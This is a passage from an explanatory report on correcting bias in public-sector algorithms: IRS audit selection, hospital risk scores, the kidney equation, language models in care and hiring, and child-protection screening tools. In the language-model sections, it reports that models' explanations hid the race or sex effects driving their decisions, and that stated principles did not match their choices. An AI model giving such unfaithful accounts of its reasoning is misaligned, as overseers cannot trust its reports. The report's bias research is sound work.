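Audits of business income take more time and expertise than other audits. The IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. In the simulation, predicting all unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit from about $33 to about $345.

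Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. The simulated average underpayment rises by about $4,200 per audit, while the cost rises by about $310. This comparison assumes a larger budget. With a fixed budget, the IRS might well find less money than before, as in the earlier simulation with capped spending. The researchers accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term.

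Thomas Hertz, an IRS researcher and co-author of the study, was more skeptical about applying the idea. He told Thomson Reuters that it was not feasible for the agency to simply copy the study's approach, because the revenue estimates hold only for full audits, which take about 18 hours each, whereas a typical EITC audit by mail takes about an hour and a half.

A compromise would keep the current share of business audits and change only how the IRS ranks returns. In the simulation, this selected more Black claimants than the unrestricted version did, but the racial disparity was still smaller than under existing practice. The IRS could also check some business deductions by mail, asking for receipts instead of examining all of a company's books.

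The choice of target is partly political. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement to protect the EITC from cuts by Republicans in Congress, and federal law still requires agencies to measure improper payments. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

### How the IRS responded

The researchers released their first version in January 2023, and the IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May. The agency's research pointed to missing family data and an aging scoring model. "There is no magic bullet that we know of," Hertz said of the findings that June, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

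The IRS then changed several things at once:

- It worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parents' details. This helped much more for mothers than for fathers, and the gaps remained larger for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones.
- In 2024 it replaced the old scoring model, though the new one still works within the Dependent Database.
- It planned a trial of a machine-learning model that would find ineligible credit claims without the old rules.
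- In August 2024 it began a trial of mail audits that check the business expenses of people who claim the EITC or similar credits.
- It started far fewer EITC audits.

Only the trial on business expenses clearly moves toward the target that Elzayn and colleagues proposed. In a pilot, the new scoring model had a lower no-change rate, but GAO noted that it also selected a high share of people who did not respond or sent too little evidence, so it may have kept an old problem.

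The cut in audits was the largest immediate change. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that the division handling most of these audits started 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. This spares many Black families an audit, but it does not make selection more equal. If the IRS had cut audits evenly from the 2014 rates, it would have audited 1.41% of Black claimants and 0.49% of others. The gap would have shrunk from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

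TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet and had set no goal for reducing the gap. The IRS wanted most of the audits to close before it estimated the race of the people it had selected. IRS officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, a standard that resembles equalized odds. TIGTA thought it unclear how the IRS would measure this. The IRS could use the random audits, as Elzayn and colleagues did to compare people who underpaid by similar amounts.

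The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity had reached a similar conclusion the previous September. In its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), it called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would work.

Little evidence has appeared since. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, including one to write guidance for detecting bias in the Dependent Database. The latest IRS updates on them were from January 2025. The trial on business expenses was due to produce preliminary results in June 2025, but it is unclear whether the IRS has published any.

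The IRS has lost many of the people it would need for harder audits. GAO found that by May 2025 the agency had lost more than a quarter of its most essential tax examiners and revenue officers. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale.

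Pressure to return to the old target may also grow. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. These figures do not show that fewer audits caused the rise. But the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity found that earlier reports on improper payments had led Congress and government watchdogs to push the IRS into auditing more EITC claimants.

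### Hospital care: cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of an algorithm trained to predict the wrong thing comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra support, such as more attention from nurses. The developer wanted to find people with complex health needs but trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

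Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Cost therefore understated how sick Black patients were, though it seems a reasonable substitute because sick people need more treatment. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. An auditor who compared scores with recorded costs would have found the algorithm well calibrated and missed this disparity.

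The hospital in the study automatically considered patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and 17.7% of those patients were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would rise to 46.5% if the hospital selected equally sick people regardless of race. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) cite this result in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* to argue that auditors should ask who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered.

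The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation and would be hard to match in practice, because the researchers had to know how many chronic illnesses each person had. They repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patient above the cut-off with the sickest Black patient below it, until the two were equally ill. The effect was smaller when they trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

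The researchers also worked with the developer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is unusually good evidence for a remedy, because the remedy required no data on race in the finished model and no separate thresholds. But the evidence comes from a test, and it is unclear how many hospitals, if any, later switched to the revised label. That label, a count of chronic conditions, can also understate the needs of the same people who were overlooked when the label was cost, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

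### Removing race from the kidney equation

Doctors judge how well a person's kidneys work by estimating how fast they filter blood. The estimate comes from an equation, not a learned AI system. Researchers fitted the equation by measuring filtration directly in several thousand people and using regression to relate the results to age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The remedy is relevant to AI systems because the equation, like a risk score, combines inputs into a number that is compared with a threshold.

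A widely used 2009 version of the equation also included race. It multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients because Black participants in the original studies had, on average, higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function. A Black patient's estimated kidney function was therefore about 16% higher than that of a non-Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level.

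American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. The race factor raised a Black patient's result of 18 to 20.9, which was too high to qualify. A Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to 17.3 before waiting time could start. If kidney function declined by 1.5 points a year, the delay would be nearly two years.

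The simplest remedy would have been to delete the race factor and leave everything else unchanged. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared deleting the factor with fitting a new equation that excluded race from the start.

| Equation using creatinine | Typical error for Black people | Typical error for others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
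| 2009 equation with the race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Refitting spreads the error between the groups, but their typical errors are now 7.5 points apart, compared with 3.2 for the original equation, so people who care most about equal accuracy can reasonably object. Supporters reply that race is a poor substitute for whatever biological differences affect creatinine, and that mistakenly delaying a transplant does more harm than mistakenly bringing one forward. Adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, gave more accurate results and smaller differences between the groups. As with the IRS's effort to fill in missing details about parents, better information can reduce a gap that no adjustment of the old inputs would remove.

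Two American kidney organizations recommended the new equation in 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules for transplants, banned race-based estimates from July 2022.

### Giving back lost waiting time

Correcting the equation did not restore waiting time to patients the old one had already delayed, so in December 2022 the network ordered hospitals to look for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race factor. Hospitals had a year from January 2023 to check their records, notify candidates and apply to have the lost time restored. None of the other cases described so far included this kind of correction, although the Dutch government paid compensation to students.

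By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had regained waiting time, about two years on average, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that ran the system. More than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Some would have received one anyway, so to estimate how many transplants the order brought forward, researchers would need to compare these candidates with similar people whose waiting time did not change.

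The order has drawn two kinds of objection. One is that donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list moves down others who had no part in the original mistake. The network answers that those others had gained their places partly because of a faulty measurement. A ranking that ignored the lost time would have preserved that advantage.

Others object that the order does too little. It depends on old blood tests, which some patients never had or can no longer obtain. It also covers only people who reached the waiting list, so it can't help patients whose doctors never referred them because of an inflated estimate of their kidney function. It also can't help those who died before the change.

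## Correcting language models used in decisions

Public bodies increasingly use general language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. An office can ask one for a yes or no on an application, or for a summary of a case file that an employee then relies on. More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's announcement *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). It is unclear which models they use, according to the version of the announcement on AlphaGalileo, a research news service.

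### What a buyer can still change

An agency that buys a general model usually cannot re-weight the model's training data. The Kamiran and Calders weights need a group and a label for every training example, but most passages in a language model's training text have neither. Suppliers also rarely share that text. A fairness constraint limits a gap in particular decisions, but the supplier doesn't know what decisions each buyer will make. Retraining the model would cost far more than most agencies could pay. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), which examines child welfare among other services, warns that buying AI can create an imbalance of power between agencies and companies.

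An office could train some models further on its own past cases and re-weight those cases, but it would need reliable labels, which Amsterdam lacked. Group thresholds work only if the model produces a score, so they can't be applied to a written summary.

The office can still change its instructions to the model, remove details that identify a person's group, edit the numbers inside the model, or test several models and switch to a better one. Researchers have tried these remedies in experiments, but did not study how a corrected model performed when an agency used it to make real decisions.

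### How summaries described men's and women's needs

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries of real care records from a London local authority. In these records, social workers described what help an older person needed. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 model to correct typing errors and then copy each record with the person's sex swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman excluded records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, leaving 617 pairs.

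Four models then summarized both versions of every record at six length limits. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, and Meta's BART and Google's T5 in 2019. Because the two versions differed only in the person's sex, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table shows how often words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

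| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma often described a man as having a "complex medical history" and a woman with the same record as managing well "despite" her limitations. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Gemma used the word "text" more often for women because it tended to begin their summaries by describing the document instead of the person. The differences arose mainly because Gemma left out women's conditions, not because it invented conditions for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses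 across all the models.

Wording matters because councils allocate care according to need. A manager who reads that a man is disabled and has a complex history may act faster, or approve more help, than one who reads that a woman is coping. Visiting the person should correct some of these impressions, but Rickman thinks expecting a visit to correct them all is optimistic.

The study did not measure care decisions, so an effect on care is a reasonable inference rather than a finding. The average differences were also modest. Summaries for men contained about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms. But these averages do not show the effect on a woman whose summary leaves out a serious fall. The records were all under 500 words, and longer files might give different results.

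Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found almost no bias in summaries written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Working with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security, they had each model summarize short invented requests, removed words that revealed the person's age, sex or background, and asked it to decide each request from the summary alone. The decisions hardly differed between groups. This method would miss a change of tone that affects a social worker but not the model, and requests of about 120 words contain little that a summary could omit.

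Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found significant differences by race and sex in open models' summaries of life-story interviews, and larger models were sometimes worse. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that police summaries could similarly emphasize different things depending on a person's sex. An agency therefore needs to test a model on the kind of documents the agency handles.

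### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) tested this by giving Claude 2.0 short descriptions of people in 70 hypothetical decisions, including whether to grant welfare benefits. Without an instruction, the model favored women and non-white people and disadvantaged older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or that it should ignore personal characteristics, brought these differences close to zero.

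Huijzer and Chen got a weaker result with similar decisions. Their best instruction gave the model rules about equality, the role of an unbiased expert and a step-by-step procedure to follow. It reduced the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27% on average.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that success in a simple test may not carry over to realistic settings. They added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman to 111 real resumes, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every request included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

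Karvonen and Marks gave language models a simple hiring prompt with anti-bias instructions, and the average racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four models with publicly downloadable weights. They then added a company name (Meta), the job's possible locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same anti-bias instructions, the gap in one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from about 2 points to nearly 12. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average gaps of about 7 to 9 points.

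The models favored Black candidates over white ones and tended to favor women over men, usually by a smaller margin. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause.

Asking the commercial models for reasons before the answer reduced their average racial gap to 4 points or less, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in place of Sonnet 4. The gap rose again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the models were told to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. A benefits office with few places on a program might well add a similar instruction without suspecting that it could affect fairness.

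Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have exposed the bias. In one case, it recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same resume. It noted both candidates' government and military background, but treated the skills as transferable only for Williams.

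An instruction can also make decisions worse while making the treatment of groups more equal. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared models' answers to 65 yes-or-no questions when the person's race and sex were included and when they were left out. It measured differences in log-odds, a scale on which a rise of 1 takes a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

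| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its answer without race and sex |
|---|---|
| Race and sex, no instruction | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and sex | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the differences between groups but also changed many answers for all groups. Suppose a model would give each of two applicants a 40% chance of approval if it didn't know their race. If an instruction raises both chances to 90%, the applicants are treated equally, but the office approves people it would otherwise have refused. An office that tests an instruction should check the overall approval rate as well as the gap between groups.

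A model's stated principles are not a reliable guide to its decisions. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), an experiment on immigration decisions, found that the GPT models slightly preferred women when choosing between applicants, even though GPT-3.5 responded that sex should not influence immigration decisions.

### Removing identifying details

A model can't be influenced by a detail it never receives. Christian and Mazor let models remove race and sex from a question, send it to a fresh copy of themselves, and then use the copy's answer. This made decisions fairer, though the models sometimes overrode the copy. When told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 consulted the copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of the questions it sent still revealed the person's sex through pronouns. An office could avoid both problems by removing these details before giving the file to the model.

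Even when resumes have no names, other details can act as proxies, as they do in ordinary scoring models. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on resumes without names. The team, which included staff of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, wrote 100 resumes for real job advertisements and made 40 versions of each, changing only the candidate's languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies.

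Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages listed on a resume. They relied on activities, volunteering and hobbies together to identify sex. When the models compared each version of a resume with one that had no such details, the win rates of the most and least favored groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Resumes suggesting Chinese or white men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women often did worst. The average gap rose to 7.2 points when the models were asked to explain their choices, although the effect varied by model and could be due to chance.

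Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details on purpose, so the gap measures how sensitive the models are to such details, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. An employer could delete hobbies from a resume and lose little useful information. A council can't always do the same with a care record, because a person's language determines whether they need an interpreter, and some illnesses affect only one sex.

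*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that signs of race, sex and age in a user's writing influenced language models' answers in five areas, including government benefits. Removing these signs would mean rewriting the user's message, which could change its meaning.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks instead tried to remove the information from inside the model. A language model processes each word in a series of stages called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a concept such as a person's sex often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, a particular pattern in which some go up and others go down.

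The edit has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for race and sex at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups. Divide each number by how much it normally varies, then scale the result to a length of one.
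3. Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and take the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a real resume, move every word's activations to that midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

The last step uses this formula:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is the position along it, b is the midpoint and v′ is the edited list. Suppose the average position is 6 for texts about white people and 2 for texts about Black people, so the midpoint is 4. A word at 5.5 and a word at 2.5 both move to 4, so later stages can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

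The researchers used the short invented cases from Tamkin and colleagues to find the directions, then applied the edit to real resumes. The table gives the size of the racial gap in interview rates, in percentage points. The averages cover all four anti-bias instructions.

| Model | Simple test, average | With company details, average | After the edit, average | After the edit, largest with any one instruction |
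|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

This is a large improvement, but the averages overstate it because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The edited Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points with one instruction, more than the 3.6 points before the edit, and favored men by 3.2 points with another. Its average gap by sex across the four instructions was only 0.7 points. Each rate is based on about 220 decisions per group, so some of the remaining gaps may be due to chance. An office would use only one instruction, so it should test the one it plans to use.

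The edit also worked when resumes contained a less direct clue to race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in an alumni group, either from a historically Black college or from a mostly white one. Even without names, the largest average gap was 7.6 points before the edit, which reduced it to about 2.

The edit had side effects. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In the realistic test, it raised Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate from 54% to 67% and lowered Mistral's from 40% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, because its acceptance rate with the first instruction rose for both groups, from 43% to 72% for white candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. In a benefits system, a shift of that size would change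 how many people get help.

This edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers tried it only on open-weight models. A council that uses a commercial model over the internet would have to ask the supplier to make the edit.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also test how changing them affects its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes such a test for credit decisions. The researchers add the average difference between groups to the activations and count how many decisions change. If many do, the model holds group information that can affect decisions, even if its ordinary decisions look equal.

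### Testing and switching models

Switching models can greatly reduce bias and requires no access to their internals. In Rickman's test, replacing Gemma with Llama 3 would have removed every measured difference between men and women. But Rickman cites other research in which Llama 3 showed more bias when summarizing Wikipedia content, so no model is a safe choice for every task.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap a field experiment found among large American employers. Nine of the newer models significantly favored Black candidates, by up to 3 points,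 and four showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

A model's maker and size don't reliably predict its bias. Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 had the largest gap in favor of Black candidates, while its larger Llama 3.3 had almost no racial gap but favored women. Tan and colleagues also found no clear pattern by size or maker. In their Singapore test, Chinese and white men received most of the advantage, so a result from American hiring may not predict even the direction of bias elsewhere.

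The context a model is given affects its bias as much as the choice of model does. Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash basic facts about each job and found a racial gap of 0.4 points. Karvonen and Marks gave a preview version of the same model details about Meta as the employer and measured an average gap of about 8 points. An agency should test a model with the exact instructions, forms and background documents that its staff will use.

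Unlike the tests for ordinary scoring models, swapping names or pronouns doesn't require the agency to know anyone's real race or sex. The agency can create the paired cases itself, which would help an office like DWP that lacks such data. But the test shows only whether the swapped name or pronoun changes the answer. A model that wrongly refused every applicant would pass, so the agency still has to compare error rates, which requires data on people's groups.

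The agency also has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial gap favored white candidates in 2023 and Black candidates in 2024, and was close to zero in 2026. An instruction written to counter the 2023 gap could have widened the 2024 gap.

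## Leaving the decision to people: child-protection hotlines

Agencies that use risk scores, including DWP, Sweden's benefits agency and the Home Office, often defend them by saying that a person makes the final decision. Some of the best evidence on this defence comes from American child-protection hotlines. In the counties studied, workers who received a score did not simply follow it, and racial gaps mostly stayed the same or narrowed. Studies of judges have been less encouraging.

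A reviewer reduces bias only if they notice the model's mistakes, which usually takes information the model lacks, and don't add a larger bias of their own. In the invented benefits office, the model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in each group. Suppose an employee reviews every flag and clears 60% of the honest people flagged in A but only 30% of those in B. The false positive rates fall to 8% in A and 14% in B. The review spares 138 people a needless check but creates a gap between the groups' false positive rates that the model did not have. This risk is realistic, since Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased too. If the employee sees only flagged applications, nobody finds the 120 errors that the model missed.

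*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite ways people misuse a model. Automation bias is relying on a model too much, by acting on a wrong flag or overlooking a problem the model did not flag. Algorithm aversion is ignoring a useful model after seeing it make mistakes.

### How Allegheny County screens reports

By 2021, 26 US states had considered using predictive models in child welfare, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The best-studied model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. About 13.5% of residents in the county, which includes Pittsburgh, are Black, but roughly half of the reports to its hotline involve a Black child.

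State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse, so the tool affects only other reports, most of which allege neglect, such as poor hygiene or inadequate housing. A call screener decides whether to send an investigator or close each of these reports. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that before 2016 screeners could look up a family's history but had little guidance on how to use it. Screeners also almost never found out what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

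The first version of the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped the prediction of repeat reports because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department. The tool now predicts whether a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. It uses records from child protection, courts, jails and other county services, but does not use race.

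The model scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score. Households with more children are therefore more likely to show a high score. Reports involving Black children tend to list more children, so showing only the highest score could itself widen a racial gap.

If the highest score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a screener who wants to close the report needs a supervisor's approval. Later versions also show a low-risk notice that recommends closing the report, but the screener can disregard this recommendation without approval. Investigators never see the score.

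### Workers' decisions compared with the score alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. Their simulation assumed the county would investigate every child the score rated as high risk. After the county sent corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*.

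| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Interviews suggest one reason workers did not reproduce the score's larger gap. A worker quoted in a summary by the research lab GroupLens (2022) checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse, because a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

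But the simulation makes the workers' contribution look larger than it was. The gap in the workers' decisions was almost as wide before the tool was introduced as after, so these figures show that workers resisted a new disparity, not that they reduced the old one. The two gaps are also harder to compare because about 59% of Black and white children combined would be investigated under the simulated rule, compared with about 47% under the workers' decisions. The county also never planned to base decisions on the score alone.

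The corrected data also reversed the finding that the score alone was more accurate than the workers. In the original analysis, the score was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the new one, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The comparison is difficult because an investigation can change what happens to a child, and because workers are not trying to predict the outcomes that the model predicts.

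### When the score was wrong

A software fault provided a more direct test of whether screeners notice the tool's mistakes. For part of the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Among the families they visited, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the workers had picked the right families.

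Workers caught fewer of the scores that were too high. The effect was clearest among reports that the tool marked for investigation by default. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this mark and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken defaults.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give plausible reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the details of the call, which the model did not use, and could open the original records, where the information was correct. They had also done the job for years without a score. It is not known whether people hired after 2016 would do as well.

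Hotline workers can probably catch a software fault more easily than bias. If a fault makes the model count a mother's past arrests as zero, a worker can find the error by checking her file. But if police arrest people in her neighborhood more often for the same behavior, the file will show the same arrests the model counted, and a worker who checks it will find nothing wrong.

### What changed after 2016

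Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before screeners had the tool, they investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, roughly half. The removal estimate is less certain than the investigation estimate. It uses abuse reports, which the county always investigates, to account for other changes over the same period.

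The improvement came mainly from reports scoring above 17, where the county restricted workers' discretion by making investigation the default. The gap in investigations among these reports shrank by 6 points, or about two thirds, and stayed smaller. Across all reports, the gap narrowed sharply in the year the tool was introduced, then partly widened again.

This result is compatible with the finding that workers moderated a biased score. Black families have higher scores on average, so following the score in every case would mean investigating many more of them. But among families with the same high score, screeners had been investigating Black families more often than white ones, and the default narrowed that gap.

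Screeners also seem to have missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports that they closed and that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. These figures are based on the assumption that every removal was correct, which may not be true.

Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool and disclose interests in a related consulting company. The researchers compared reports from before and after the tool was introduced, so another change at the same time could explain part of the result. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes an earlier evaluation, commissioned by the county, that used similar methods. It suggested that decisions had become more accurate, particularly for white children,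 but covered only 17 months.

### Criticism of the records behind the score

Objections to the score's inputs remain even if investigations become fairer. Families who rely on public services leave more traces in county databases than families who can pay for private help. The original model used public-welfare and behavioral-health records, so it could include a mother's treatment for depression at a county clinic but not treatment by a private therapist she paid herself. Such records can act as proxies for disability as well as poverty, and using them could deter parents from seeking help. The designers of a similar tool in Colorado excluded disability, race and ethnicity from its inputs.

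*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes the related concern that families in the child welfare system are already over-surveilled and that models such as Allegheny's build this into their predictions.

Human review offers limited protection here because the screener sees a score without reasons and cannot tell whether a mental-health record raised it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports above the default threshold, workers investigated families in poor and wealthier neighborhoods about equally often. That is reassuring about the overrides, but the comparison does not test whether the scores themselves were fair to poor families.

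Families can't easily challenge a score either, because neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to see it, the Associated Press reported. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, defends the tool, saying it helps workers who would otherwise make around 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*.

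### A randomized trial in Colorado

A randomized trial can separate the effect of a score from other changes. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together*) ran one covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household first appeared in the trial, a computer randomly decided whether workers could see its scores, and the household kept that status if someone reported it again.

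Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. After someone had read out the allegation, a team member looked up each child's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk of removal within two years. The model that produced the score had no information about the current allegation. For families in the control group, the screen showed no score. Workers did not have to use the tool, but they mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

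Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's judgments. Children in the control group averaged 0.17 later hospital admissions with an injury. Access to the score reduced this by 21%, although a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment gave slightly stronger evidence. The researchers did not detect a change in removals or new reports, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

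The racial results are striking but uncertain. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar risk, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. In a group that small, chance alone could move a rate of 50% by about 20 points in either direction. The investigation rate for all Black children fell by 13 points, which could also be due to chance.

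The score also appeared to narrow gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income in later harm to children, but the changes were not statistically significant after a software error was corrected. Earlier versions of the study had reported strong statistical evidence for them, which Grimon and Mills traced to the error.

### How the Colorado workers used the score

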